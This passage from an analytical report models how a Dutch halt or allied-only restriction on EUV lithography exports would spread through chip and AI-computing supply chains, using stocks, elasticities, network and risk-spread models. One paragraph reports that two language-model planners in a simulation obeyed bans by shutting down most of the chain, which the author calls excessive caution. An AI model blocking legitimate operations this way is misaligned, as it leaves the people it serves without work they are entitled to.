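| 3 | 60 | 0 | 80 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 90 |
| 5 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The packaging plant first cuts output in month three and the server maker in month four. A stock worth $n$ months of use lasts $n/s$ months when a share $s$ of deliveries is missing, so the packaging plant's one-month stock lasts $1/0.4$, or two and a half months. Over the five months, 200 sets of memory fail to arrive, but the server maker installs only 50 fewer accelerators because the two stocks cover the other 150. The stocks can be used only once, so the full 40% cut reaches the servers from month five.

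Cloud customers notice even less at first. If the cloud company started with 2,000 accelerators, it has 2,450 after five months instead of 2,500, a shortfall of 2%. By the end of the year the shortfall is about 10%. An analyst who looks at cloud capacity a few months after a restriction starts may wrongly conclude that the restriction has had no effect.

Firms in Hamid and colleagues' model also try to refill their stocks. At the start of month two, the packaging plant has 40 fewer sets than its target. If it aims to close the gap over two months, it orders 120 sets from suppliers that can deliver only 60. Orders therefore rise during a shortage and overstate how much buyers use.

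How long a real supply chain could withstand a disruption depends on stock levels, which firms seldom publish. According to Hamid and colleagues, earlier models of this type made no serious attempt to fit settings such as stock levels to data. They tested a faster way to infer stocks from output, using a model with 1,000 firms. Their method fitted the data better after 300 runs than a standard method did after 30,000. But the data came from the model itself, so the test shows only that the method can work if the model is right.

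Stocks may also matter less than the example suggests. *Economic impacts of a drastic gas supply shock and short-term mitigation strategies* (2024) found that halving all industries' stocks lowered output by at most 1%, or 3.5% with strictly fixed recipes. Missing inputs seldom limited production, partly because struggling industries also ordered less from others. In the model, however, all firms in a sector make the same good, which limits how far shortages spread. This is a serious flaw for chips, because a surplus of phone chips would make up for a shortage of HBM in such a model.

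### Loss through price and loss through supply

Akimitsu's argument about cheap but essential inputs follows from a short calculation. Let $C$ be the cost of making one unit of a product, $p_i$ the price of an input and $x_i$ the amount of it in each unit. A firm that already produces as cheaply as it can gains almost nothing by rearranging its inputs after a small price rise $dp_i$. Its cost therefore goes up by about $x_i\,dp_i$. In percentage terms,

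$$\frac{dC}{C} = \theta_i\,\frac{dp_i}{p_i}, \qquad \theta_i = \frac{p_i x_i}{C}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the input's share of the cost. For a mineral such as gallium that share is tiny, which is why Akimitsu sees the danger in a halt of supply and hardly any in a higher price. A model that works only through prices would miss that danger.

Further along the chain, the price of electricity does matter to whoever runs an AI model. Electricity is the largest operating cost, although it is much less than the hardware costs.

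Elliott and Jackson find the same split between long-run and short-run losses for a whole economy. In the long run, workers and suppliers adjust, and Hulten's theorem applies. Under the theorem, a small percentage fall in an industry's productivity costs the economy the same percentage of its spending on the industry's product. The world market for integrated circuits is about $500 billion, so a 5% fall costs around $25 billion. In the short run, a 5% shortage of circuits cuts production of everything that contains them by 5%. Those products are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is around $250 billion. Both market values are annual, so a three-month shortage would cost roughly a quarter as much.

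The larger figure is an upper limit. If the disrupted producers keep a fraction $\lambda$ of their output, and $F$ is the set of final products that depend on them, then

$$\frac{\text{GDP lost}}{\text{GDP}} \le (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\sum_{f \in F} p_f\,y_f}{\text{GDP}}$$

where $p_f$ and $y_f$ are the price and output of product $f$. The loss reaches this limit if the disruption hits every producer of an input and all makers of each product use the same inputs. The first condition holds for EUV machines, which have one producer. The second holds only in part, because DUV can replace EUV for some advanced chips.

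In the medium run, scarce chips begin to go to the products where they are worth most as prices adjust. Carmakers outbid makers of cheap toys, for example, which reduces the total loss. HBM is harder to reallocate among products because most of it goes into accelerators, although the accelerators themselves can still go to the highest bidder.

Evidence from Japan's 2011 earthquake indicates that shortages grow as they spread. Elliott and Jackson cite a study that attributes 0.47 percentage points of lost growth to the earthquake, including its effects on customers and suppliers elsewhere. Damage within the stricken area accounted for less than 0.1 points.

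### Substitution at a cost

Most economic models let a firm replace some of a missing input with others. The usual formula has a constant elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how readily buyers switch. If an input becomes 1% more expensive relative to the others, firms use about $\sigma$% less of it relative to them. When the supply of one input falls from $x_0$ to $x$ and all others stay the same, output falls from $Y_0$ to $Y$:

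$$\frac{Y}{Y_0} = \left[(1-\theta) + \theta\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the input's cost share before the shortage. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the formula approaches the fixed recipe. When $\sigma$ equals one, it becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, $(x/x_0)^\theta$. The table shows how much output remains under the formula.

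| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Half the input lost, cost share 10% | Half the input lost, cost share 1% | All of the input lost, cost share 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 82% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 99% | 0% |
| 1 | 93% | 99% | 0% |
| 2 | 94% | 99% | 81% |

The result depends heavily on whether the elasticity $\sigma$ is zero or small, and much less on whether it is one or two. If an input has a cost share of 1%, an elasticity of 0.5 means that losing half of it does almost no harm. With an elasticity above one, the firm can produce without the input, so setting it to two for EUV assumes that there is no chokepoint.

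Evidence for the right elasticity is patchy. Akimitsu cites a US government estimate that doubling the price of heavy rare earths would cut their content in certain magnets by about 43%, an elasticity of roughly 0.8. But this reduction comes from using less of the material in each magnet, and a manufacturer that receives none still couldn't make them. Buyers also don't always respond smoothly to prices. Copper has cost more than 3.5 times as much as aluminium for most of the past five years, yet the large switch to aluminium that industry long expected at a ratio of three hasn't happened.

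The studies that Elliott and Jackson review found that firms could hardly replace lost inputs within a quarter but had some success within a year. Using a single elasticity of substitution for a five-year scenario would therefore overstate early substitution, understate later substitution, or both.

Elliott and Jackson argue that a modeller cannot represent the short run simply by choosing a low elasticity. Their example is a pandemic that closes an industry for a quarter of the year. A standard model treats the closure as a 25% fall in productivity, so the modelled industry hires more workers and makes up much of the lost output, which closed factories cannot do. An export ban works like the closure. Hiring more people at ASML would not get a machine to a buyer barred from receiving one, so the model has to represent the ban as a limit on quantity.

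Their own model replaces the smooth curve with a list of recipes. One recipe for a chip might use EUV, and another might use three DUV exposures per layer, each with fixed amounts of every other input. Every plant keeps its current recipe in the short run and can choose another only in what they call the very long run. This suits lithography well, because a plant cannot replace 10% of an EUV machine with slightly more of something else.

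### Removing countries from a trade network

Removal studies need only the trade links between countries, so analysts can use them without data on recipes, stocks and elasticities, which they often lack. The analyst deletes a country and all its links, then checks how much of the network stays connected, often by counting the countries in the largest group that trade still connects. If ten countries trade only with one hub, deleting the hub reduces the largest group from eleven countries to one, while deleting any other country reduces it only to ten.

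NSDPI's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025), a series of papers from a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, applies this approach to 18 materials, including gallium, rare gases and the chemicals in photoresist. It builds a separate network for each material and year from 79,780 UN records of countries' annual exports between 1988 and 2024. In the simulations NSDPI published in May 2025, removing the top 10% of trading countries broke up the whole network for many key materials.

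The result is less alarming than it sounds. The UN database covers more than 200 countries, so losing 10% could mean losing as many as 20 at once, which no government can cause with an export ban. The study also does not cover lithography machines, so it is more relevant to Chinese retaliation in materials than to either EUV scenario.

A second round in June ranked countries by the shock their removal would cause. NSDPI found the United States especially exposed to exporters of processed materials, among them China, Britain and Germany. China depended less on its suppliers overall, but heavily on Brazil, Myanmar and Thailand. By July the institute was warning that the trade data it used reflect past investment, and that a country may buy from a supplier out of habit even though it could easily switch. The July paper identified the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Turkey, the United States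 and Japan as both dominant in certain materials and hard to replace. NSDPI acknowledged that this result gave too little weight to China, the dominant producer of gallium and rare earths, so the ranking is a weak guide to which country could do the most damage.

Removing a whole country is also a poor way to model the scenarios. Deleting the Netherlands to represent a full halt removes its DUV machines and everything else it sells or buys. Deleting only the EUV links avoids this and works for the allied-only restriction too.

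A plain removal study does not model time either. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026) simulates the car industry week by week. Each week, a firm's chance of dropping out rises with the share of its supplies that it has lost. When the first failures were scattered at random, the median later failure came in week 6.5. It came in week 4.5 in a scenario based on the 2011 Japanese earthquake, where neighbouring firms failed together and buyers lost several suppliers at once. Of the later failures, 61% were at least two links away from where the disruption began, so a study of direct customers alone would have missed most of them.

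Rabobank's sector network removes nothing. It measures how central each sector is, on the assumption that shocks to central sectors spread furthest. The measure is eigenvector centrality, which gives a sector a high score if it trades heavily with other sectors that have high scores:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_j a_{ij}\,c_j$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the value of trade between sectors $i$ and $j$, and $\kappa$ is a constant that keeps the scores consistent. With 45 industries in each of 67 economies, the network has 3,015 nodes. Rabobank ranks each node once by what it buys and once by what it sells, then averages the two ranks. The US financial sector ranks first, which the bank considers a good sign for the method given the 2008 crisis. Taiwan and South Korea have very central electronics sectors for economies of their size, while the Dutch electronics sector ranks around 600th. Rabobank concludes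 that shocks to the chip industry are likely to spill over into the rest of the economy.

That conclusion is plausible, but the ranking doesn't measure the size of the spillover. It also has no separate chip sector. Rabobank groups computers and electronics, electrical equipment and other machinery together, so the Dutch figure combines ASML with makers of ordinary machines.

### Risk that spreads above a threshold

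Semi-Sim, the simulated chip supply chain described earlier, takes its rule from models of infectious disease. Each node has a risk score, and at every step risk passes along the links from supplier to buyer. In *From Topology to Trajectory*, published in April 2026, Jia Luo gives the rule as

$$R_{i,t+1} = (1-\gamma)R_{i,t} + \sum_{j} w_{ji}\,\max(0,\; R_{j,t}-\tau)$$

The sum runs over the suppliers $j$ of node $i$. The recovery rate $\gamma$ is the share of a node's own risk that fades in one step, and $w_{ji}$ is how strongly node $i$ depends on supplier $j$. The threshold $\tau$ is the level that a supplier's risk must exceed before any of it spreads.

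Take a chipmaker with a risk of 10 and one supplier with a risk of 80, and let $\gamma$ be 0.3, $w$ 0.5 and $\tau$ 20. After one step the chipmaker's risk is

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (80-20) = 7 + 30 = 37$$

Had the supplier's risk been 20 or less, the chipmaker's would have fallen to 7.

If the supplier's risk stays at 80, the chipmaker's risk then rises to 56, 69 and 78 in successive steps and eventually approaches 100. If the supplier's risk also fades by 30% a step, the chipmaker's peaks at 44 in the second step and then declines. The rule therefore assumes that a supplier recovers even while a ban is still in force, unless the modeller resets its risk at every step. The rule also sets no upper limit on risk. The later version, in *ReflectiChain*, uses a recovery rate of 0.1. With that rate and the other values in the example unchanged, the chipmaker's risk would approach 300, although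 Luo's other formulas treat 100 as the maximum.

A score of 37 is also hard to interpret, because it does not correspond to any number of lost wafers. Semi-Sim keeps track of stocks separately, adding what a node buys and subtracting what it ships:

$$I_{i,t+1} = I_{i,t} + q^{\text{buy}}_{i,t} - q^{\text{ship}}_{i,t}$$

This equation has no term for risk. It also doesn't specify how inputs are turned into outputs, so the machines TSMC buys and the chips it ships count as units of the same thing.

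The risk rule can easily represent a full halt. The modeller holds ASML's risk at a high value, and it spreads to every customer. The rule can't represent an allied-only restriction, because ASML has one score for all its buyers, and raising it also raises the risk of allied buyers. Deleting the link to the barred buyer is worse, because it lowers that buyer's risk. In the example, the chipmaker would lose the 30 points that came from its supplier, and its risk would fall from 10 to 7. A company that can no longer buy machines would score as safer than before. To fix this, the modeller has to give each link its own risk, high for barred buyers and low for allied ones.

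*ReflectiChain* allows links to close, and one of its ten policy rules forbids sending goods with military uses through non-allied nodes. But its risk equation still gives each node a single score.

Risk in Semi-Sim also moves only downstream. If ASML loses its Chinese customers, its own score does not change, however much revenue it loses. Elliott and Jackson deal with both problems in another part of their model. A government there can choose which customers receive less. The model follows the shortage downstream and then follows the cancelled orders back upstream, counting the workers who become idle in each country. From this they calculate the power of country $i$ over country $j$:

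$$\text{Power}_{ij} = \max \frac{\%\text{ of GDP lost in } j}{\%\text{ of GDP lost in } i}$$

The maximum is over all the ways country $i$ could withhold or refuse goods. In the paper's example, a country with 70 workers cuts its only export to a country with 50 workers by a tenth. One worker becomes idle at home and five abroad, so the losses are 1/70 and 1/10 of GDP and the power is 7. The calculation assumes that the target does not retaliate. If the target can choose who bears its own shortages, it may pass some of the damage back, which can change the figure substantially.

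Luo built Semi-Sim to compare planners, the programs that decide what the supply chain should buy and ship when a ban begins. In Luo's planner, one language model proposes several actions and a second scores how well each complies with the rules. A learned model of the supply chain predicts each action's physical outcome, and the planner picks the action with the best combined score. It later reviews its decisions and adjusts itself. The chain was operable in 88.5% of steps with this planner, compared with 13.3% and 26.7% with two small language models used alone (Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM2.5-7B, respectively). With a standard reinforcement-learning program, it was never operable.

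The two language models scored 100 out of 100 for compliance, compared with 95.4 for Luo's planner. The language models obeyed the bans by shutting down most of the chain. Their low operability therefore mostly reflects excessive caution, which a real company losing money every week would be unlikely to share.

The range from 0% to 88.5% reflects differences between the planners, because every planner faced the same simulated network and the same kinds of bans. These percentages therefore don't predict what an export ban would do to TSMC or its customers. Luo used synthetic data because real supply data are confidential, setting the simulation's values from trade statistics and industry papers. Luo did not check the results against any actual ban. *ReflectiChain* also reports 82.3% operability when an adversary attacks the network, but this is another test of the planner. To estimate the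 effect of a ban, a modeller would have to keep the planner the same and compare runs with and without the ban.

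## A halt of all Dutch EUV exports

The full halt is the easiest of the three scenarios to specify, because it removes every EUV link leaving the Netherlands and needs no list of permitted buyers. It is also the strictest possible rule on EUV exports, which makes it a useful reference case for milder ones.

China loses nothing directly because it receives no EUV machines. The losses fall on Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Japan, which are all on good terms with the Netherlands.

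### Who buys the machines

A handful of chipmakers buy nearly all EUV machines. TSMC is ASML's largest customer, according to *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026). heise online also lists Intel, Samsung and SK hynix among the companies that order from ASML. The buyers in Japan are Micron, an American company that makes memory in Hiroshima, and Rapidus, a state-backed foundry trying to catch up with TSMC.

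ASML's regional sales figures cover all of its tools. Tom's Hardware puts South Korea at 25% and Taiwan at 22%, both behind China, while the United States received 12% of the tools. Because China buys no EUV machines, the other countries' combined share of EUV must be higher than these figures suggest.

Intel also uses EUV machines in Ireland, and EU export controls mostly apply to goods that leave the union. A real Dutch ban might therefore not cover that plant unless it included deliveries within the EU, as the full halt does by definition. The difference is small, because less than 1% of ASML's 2025 revenue came from Europe, according to its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet (cited by Casteels).

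ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its annual report, records sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, up from 44 in 2024. Four of the 48 were High-NA machines, the newest type, which have a numerical aperture of 0.55. Tom's Hardware puts EUV revenue for the year at €11.6 billion, or about €240 million a machine. At the end of 2025, ASML had a backlog of €38.8 billion, which it defines as machine orders that customers have authorised in writing but that it has not yet recorded as sales. EUV machines accounted for €25.5 billion of the backlog, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*. At the average 2025 price, that would pay for about 105 machines, more than two years of deliveries at the 2025 rate. The number on order is probably lower, because High-NA machines cost more than the average.

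Production has since sped up. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. A planned 30% increase would raise that to about 85 in 2027, and a second increase, still under study, would raise it to about 110 in 2028. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that by October ASML was looking for ways to raise its 2028 capacity further, and that some customers had shown interest in ordering equipment for 2029 and 2030. A halt would therefore begin in a market already short of machines.

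Counterpoint Research reports that memory makers placed 56% of the €13.2 billion in machine orders that ASML took in the last quarter of 2025. EUV machines accounted for €7.4 billion of that total.

### How far capacity falls behind

The earlier example of 100 machines and 20 yearly additions extends to several years with one formula. Let $K$ be the number of machines at the start, $M$ the number that plants planned to add each year, and $\delta$ the share of machines that fails each year. After $t$ years of the halt, capacity is below plan by

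$$\text{gap}(t) = 1 - \frac{K(1-\delta)^t}{K + Mt}$$

If ASML keeps servicing the installed machines, $\delta$ is close to zero. If servicing stops too, $\delta$ is positive and is assumed here to be 10%.

| Years after the halt | Planned machines | Machines with servicing | Gap | Machines without servicing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 17% | 90 | 25% |
| 2 | 140 | 100 | 29% | 81 | 42% |
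| 3 | 160 | 100 | 38% | 73 | 54% |

The plants can print as many wafers in year three as on the day the halt began if their machines are still serviced, so they lose only growth. Without servicing, capacity falls below its starting level, which would hurt even a buyer who needed no new machines.

ASML's delivery plans can replace the invented figures for machines added each year, but the number already installed is still an assumption. ASML sold 92 EUV machines in 2024 and 2025 combined and has sold them for high-volume production since about 2018, so 300 at the end of 2025 is a reasonable round figure. Adding 65 in 2026 gives 365. If the halt begins in January 2027, and ASML would otherwise have delivered 85 machines that year and 110 in each of the next two, the result is as follows.

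| End of | Planned machines | Machines with servicing | Gap | Machines without servicing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 450 | 365 | 19% | 329 | 27% |
| 2028 | 560 | 365 | 35% | 296 | 47% |
| 2029 | 670 | 365 | 46% | 266 | 60% |

The gaps are wider than in the first example because ASML plans to deliver more machines each year. They don't depend much on the assumption of 300 machines at the end of 2025. With 250, the 2029 gap with servicing would be 49%, and with 350 it would be 42%. If ASML never carried out the second expansion, the gap would be 41%.

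Counting machines probably understates the loss, because the missing machines would all have been new and the current standard model exposes 37% more wafers an hour than its predecessor. If all 100 machines in the first example are the older model and all additions are the newer one, the three-year gap in wafers is 45% instead of 38%.

Upgrades, by contrast, could raise output after a halt. ASML's finance chief said that upgrades to installed EUV machines shifted a substantial portion of the company's EUV revenue from machine sales to service in 2025. If a halt still allows upgrades, and half the installed machines are still the older model, upgrading them all would raise total output by about 16%, more than half of what a year of planned additions would bring. Plants would have made some of those upgrades anyway, so only the upgrades that the halt brought forward would narrow the gap against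 the baseline. The rules on upgrades are therefore the first thing to check when assessing whether chip output can still grow after a halt.

### From missing machines to missing computing power

A halt would affect chip output later than it affected the number of machines. A new production line takes more than a year to go from machine delivery to chip sales, so plants would spend the first year of a halt bringing the previous year's deliveries into use, and their output that year would be close to plan.

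The early damage would be to plants under construction. A new plant without EUV machines can't make the chips it was built for, so its owner has little reason to take delivery of etching, deposition and coating tools. The American and Japanese companies that make most of those tools would lose orders within months. Nordqvist points out that a delay at one stage can affect the return on a much larger investment, as it would at a half-equipped plant.

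The next table extends the first example down the supply chain to cloud companies. It assumes that the output of processors and memory, and therefore of accelerators, follows the number of machines with a one-year lag. Accelerator output is 100 in the first year. Cloud companies start with 150 accelerators, install all new ones and retire none. ASML continues to service the machines.

| Year of the halt | Gap in machines | Accelerators made, plan | Accelerators made, halt | Gap | Accelerators installed, plan | Accelerators installed, halt | Gap |
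|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 100 | 100 | 0% | 250 | 250 | 0% |
| 2 | 29% | 120 | 100 | 17% | 370 | 350 | 5% |
| 3 | 38% | 140 | 100 | 29% | 510 | 450 | 12% |

At the end of the third year, the machine gap is 38%, but cloud companies have only 12% fewer accelerators than planned and almost twice as many as at the end of the first year. Each new chip design also adds computing power, even when the number of chips stays the same. A full halt with servicing would considerably slow the growth of AI computing but not end it.

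Accelerator makers could fare better than the table suggests by taking capacity from other products. If accelerators use 20 of the 100 machines now and all 60 planned additions were meant for them, they would have used 80 of 160 machines after three years. Under the halt, they could still have 80 if makers of phone and computer chips went from 80 machines to 20. Such a complete shift is unlikely, because TSMC has long-standing customers to keep and the lines are not fully interchangeable. But AI companies are bidding high for chips, so much of the shortage would probably reach phone buyers first.

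A halt may affect processors more than memory. ASML attributes the growing use of EUV in DRAM to its cuts in the cost of each exposure. That suggests memory makers chose EUV partly to save money and could print some layers with DUV again, at a higher cost. Makers of the most advanced processors would find it harder to go back to DUV. Accelerator output would then depend mainly on TSMC's EUV capacity, even though memory makers had placed more than half of ASML's latest orders.

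Replacing missing EUV machines with new DUV machines would be slow. If each EUV exposure takes three DUV exposures, and a DUV machine processes 1.5 times as many wafers per hour as an EUV machine, then replacing 65 EUV machines would take $65 \times 3 / 1.5 = 130$ DUV machines. That is all of ASML's DUV immersion capacity for 2026, which customers already want for other layers.

The halt would affect the next generation of chips more than the present one. Intel bought the first High-NA machine designed for mass production, for a process it calls 14A, and SK hynix has another in Icheon, South Korea. ASML recorded only six High-NA sales in 2024 and 2025, and expects the machines to start supporting high-volume production in 2027. Because so few are in place, losing even a modest number of planned deliveries would leave a chipmaker far short of its plan. One with five machines and five more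 due within a year would end that year with half the machines it had planned for.

### How long machines would run without ASML

The 10% failure rate is a placeholder, and there is no published figure for how long an EUV machine runs without servicing by ASML. The three-year gap in the first example depends heavily on this rate. It is 41% if 2% of machines fail each year, which is hardly worse than with full servicing, and 79% if 30% fail each year. Half the machines would have failed after six and a half years at a 10% rate, and after less than two years at 30%.

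The way the machines work suggests a high rate. To produce EUV light, a laser hits a tiny droplet of tin twice and heats it to about 220,000 degrees Celsius, and this happens 50,000 times a second. The light source alone has more than 450,000 parts, according to *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay by Dylan, a Harvard-based researcher who earlier led policy work at the UK's AI Security Institute. ASML stations engineers with the machines, and they can learn some of the work, such as replacing the wiring around the light source's nozzle, only by doing it.

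But much of this support is already outside the Netherlands. ASML has EUV support engineers in Arizona, where it also opened a training academy in 2025, and it repairs a growing number of parts close to its customers. It reuses 90% of the parts returned from customers and its own factories. A ban on shipments from the Netherlands would leave these engineers and workshops in place. To stop servicing, the Dutch government would also have to forbid ASML's foreign subsidiaries from providing it, and the governments of Taiwan, South Korea or the United States might press them to continue.

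ASML can withdraw software and data more easily. Its control software continually corrects the machines as they print, and Casteels reports that ASML says it can account for every installed EUV machine through remote telemetry. Plants that lost updates and remote diagnosis would probably keep printing at first, but with more downtime and more spoiled wafers.

Service revenue is only a rough measure of the dependence. Quarterly results from ASML and Nordqvist add up to about €8.5 billion in revenue from servicing and upgrades in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. But this total includes work on DUV machines, and part of it comes from upgrades that a plant could do without.

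A constant failure rate is also unrealistic. Plants hold spare parts, so most machines would run normally for a while. Once a critical part ran out, owners would strip some machines to keep others running, and output would drop faster. For a scenario without servicing, it would be better to model several failure rates and delay the first failures until the assumed stock of parts runs out than to apply a 10% rate from the first day.

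### Suppliers that could cause the same halt

ASML depends on companies in other countries, and some of them could stop EUV deliveries without any Dutch decision. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds the light source with Trumpf, a German laser maker. Carl Zeiss SMT, also German, makes the mirrors, each with hundreds of layers only nanometres thick. Another ASML subsidiary, HMI in San Jose, develops the electron-beam tools that find the tiny defects that matter at EUV scale.

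The United States also has some legal control over the technology, because ASML still makes its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Dylan traces this control to the 1990s. After Congress cut funding for EUV research in 1996, Intel set up a consortium to continue it. ASML and Zeiss started a European consortium in 1998, and the two consortia merged the next year. ASML received a licence to build EUV machines and soon afterwards bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which also had a licence. Nikon and Canon did not take part because of tensions between the United States and Japan.

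China also has some influence. In early 2024, ASML began preparing for Chinese limits on rare earths, which are used in magnets in its machines. By the end of 2025, the company had seen no material effect on customers.

In a network model, a ban on American light sources or German mirrors therefore has the same result as a full halt once ASML uses up its stocks. Installed machines would also lose their supply of the banned part. Under a Dutch ban, by contrast, Cymer might still be free to send spare light-source parts straight to a plant in Arizona. A model with a single ASML node can't represent these differences, so the modeller needs separate nodes for at least the light source and the optics.

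### Whether the Netherlands could use the threat

Some European policymakers and researchers regard ASML as a source of power over AI, because TSMC can't keep expanding its production of accelerators without new EUV machines. The Netherlands could hold back the growth of AI computing by refusing export licences, and could eventually reduce existing capacity by also stopping servicing. Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the Brussels think tank Bruegel argue that Washington's need for Dutch cooperation gives Europe leverage. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, has suggested that other countries adopt an "ASML strategy" of controlling chokepoints of their own.

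The physical part of the argument is sound. Dylan reviews the possible replacements for EUV and finds that none is close to replacing it. The best known is nanoimprint lithography, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer. Canon has kept investing in it, but nobody has made stamps that can carry such small features without wearing out.

A weakness of the halt is that the Netherlands would suffer first. EUV machines brought in more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and a halt would remove that income within a quarter. ASML spent €16 billion with suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, so many other European companies would lose orders too. Europe has almost no customers who could make up for the lost sales. American cloud companies, meanwhile, would receive nearly their normal supply of accelerators for more than a year. Investors would react before the chip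 supply shrank, and a fall in the share prices of Nvidia or TSMC might put pressure on Washington at once, but the Dutch government could hardly count on that.

The threat is also poorly targeted, because a government trying to influence Washington would be halting exports to plants in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments might have had no part in the dispute.

Casteels's main objection is that EUV machines contain American technology and so fall under the Foreign Direct Product Rule. But the rule can only block sales, not compel them, so Washington could not use it to restart exports that the Netherlands had stopped. It could retaliate by withholding light sources or by blocking ASML's sales of other machines. Withholding light sources would prolong the shortage of EUV machines, so retaliation elsewhere is more plausible. Dylan mentions finance and security, where the Netherlands depends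 on the United States far more than the United States depends on it.

Europe could not make the threat collectively either. Casteels stresses that national governments license exports and that the US prefers to deal with them one at a time. The EU added some Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment to its common list in November 2025, but a halt that also covered German mirrors and lasers would still need the German government's agreement.

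Dylan offers the most direct evidence, from interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials who took part in the 2022 to 2024 talks on chip export controls. In those talks, the United States persuaded the Netherlands to restrict sales of DUV immersion machines to China. If control of ASML gave the Dutch any leverage, it should have shown there.

Some of the record suggests that the Netherlands had leverage over the United States. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, in October 2022, and an American official called this a "down payment" on an agreement. The Dutch controls came only in June 2023, months after the two governments had reached a deal. Even then, Dutch licences let ASML keep shipping to China, where it reportedly sent 21 DUV machines in October 2023 and 16 in November.

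Dylan finds most of this unconvincing. Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected the controls to slow Chinese chipmaking. The two sides had agreed on the timetable in advance. The Dutch government had not expected such large shipments, and it revoked licences for the most advanced DUV machines in January 2024, soon after the Americans learned of the sales. Several former US officials said they should have acted faster, and one called the Foreign Direct Product Rule a "pistol on the table".

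Asked why Washington didn't use that rule sooner, the officials mentioned their wish to preserve alliances and, less often, a fear that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products. None of them mentioned that the Netherlands might retaliate by withholding ASML's machines. One interviewee said that withholding them would have required more tolerance for risk than the Dutch had shown.

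These interviews are good evidence that the threat played no part in American decisions at the time, but weaker evidence about what a halt would achieve. The Dutch never threatened one, the dispute was about older machines that Nikon also sells, and former officials have reasons to deny that an ally could have frightened them. Most of the talks also took place before the present shortage of machines, so a halt in 2027 would cost American companies far more than one in 2023 would have. Dutch behaviour has changed little, though. When the MATCH Act threatened ASML's Chinese business in 2026, the Dutch government sent a trade delegation to lobby against it and applied no pressure of its own.

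Dylan concludes that a smaller power can use a chokepoint only if three conditions hold. The stronger country must be unable to replace the product easily, the halt must harm the stronger country more than the smaller one, and the smaller country must be able to withstand retaliation for long enough. The Netherlands clearly meets the first condition. The second depends on how long the halt lasts, since Dutch losses start at once and American losses build up over years. The third is the hardest for the Netherlands to meet, partly because it would have to withstand retaliation at least until the chip shortage appears.

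A long halt would also encourage buyers to replace ASML. ORF Middle East, a think tank, already proposes that Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India build a rival EUV machine together, with Japanese materials, Korean factories, Emirati money and Indian engineers. The programme would take about ten years, and the proposal gives little detail on who would make the mirrors or the light source, so it would not help anyone within the three years modelled here. But ASML's current customers have far more money and experience. If they came to see Dutch supplies as unreliable, they would have a strong reason to pay for such a project, so even an unsuccessful threat to halt exports could shorten ASML's monopoly.

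## An EUV restriction limited to allied buyers

An allied-only restriction would mostly duplicate existing Dutch controls. Since 2019 the Dutch government has required a licence to send an EUV machine to China, and it has not let ASML send any.

The Dutch controls on DUV immersion machines came later and are looser. In January 2023 the Netherlands, Japan and the United States reportedly agreed to restrict lithography tools above certain performance thresholds, but they never published the details. The Dutch rule of June 2023 required licences for the more advanced immersion machines, and a September 2024 rule covered more models. According to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a paper by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the conservative Washington think tank AEI, Chinese firms had two years to stock up between the first American controls and that extension. Under the licence requirement,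 Dutch officials can also still approve sales to plants that make older chips.

### Who would count as an ally

Dutch officials now judge EUV sales case by case. A formal rule would replace their judgment with a list of approved countries, and a country missing from the list would lose access even if nobody meant to exclude it.

The EU's general export authorisation for dual-use goods (civilian goods that also have military uses) lists the United States, Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and a few others as trusted destinations. This list would be a very poor basis for an allied-only rule because, like NATO membership, it leaves out Taiwan and South Korea. The omission does little harm today because the Dutch government can license each sale to Taiwanese and Korean buyers individually.

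The MATCH Act, the American bill on chipmaking equipment, applies the word "allied" to sellers rather than buyers. The version introduced in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), defines an "allied supplier country" as any country that makes the controlled equipment and is not a "country of concern". The Netherlands and Japan both qualify. The forbidden buyers are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus any country that the Secretary of State adds from an existing American list of arms-embargoed states. India and the Gulf monarchies are not on that list. Modelling the MATCH Act as an allied-only restriction would therefore wrongly cut off every country that belongs to neither the American nor the Chinese camp.

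The table applies three possible rules to some hard cases. It shows whether each rule would let the plant receive a new lithography machine.

| Plant | Allied-only, by location | Allied-only, by ownership | MATCH Act, original House text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix's existing memory plant in Wuxi, China | No | Yes | Yes |
| A new Korean-owned plant in China | No | Yes | No |
| A new Indian-owned plant in India | Only if India is listed | Only if India is listed | Yes |
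| A new TSMC-owned plant in the Gulf | Only if the host country is listed | Yes | Yes |
| A Chinese-owned plant in Germany | Yes | No | Yes, unless a barred Chinese company is involved |

SK hynix's Wuxi plant shows that a formal rule could be looser than present practice. A rule based on ownership would let the company install EUV machines in China, which Dutch licensing now prevents. A rule based on location would keep them out, but if it also covered DUV machines and their parts, it would slowly disable a plant that supplies memory worldwide.

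The House bill takes a middle course by letting a plant in China keep its access if it existed when the law took effect and a company based outside the countries of concern still owns and operates it. New plants get no exemption, whoever owns them. A model has to apply this exemption to each plant separately and end it when a Chinese buyer takes over. Machines delivered before the sale would stay in the plant.

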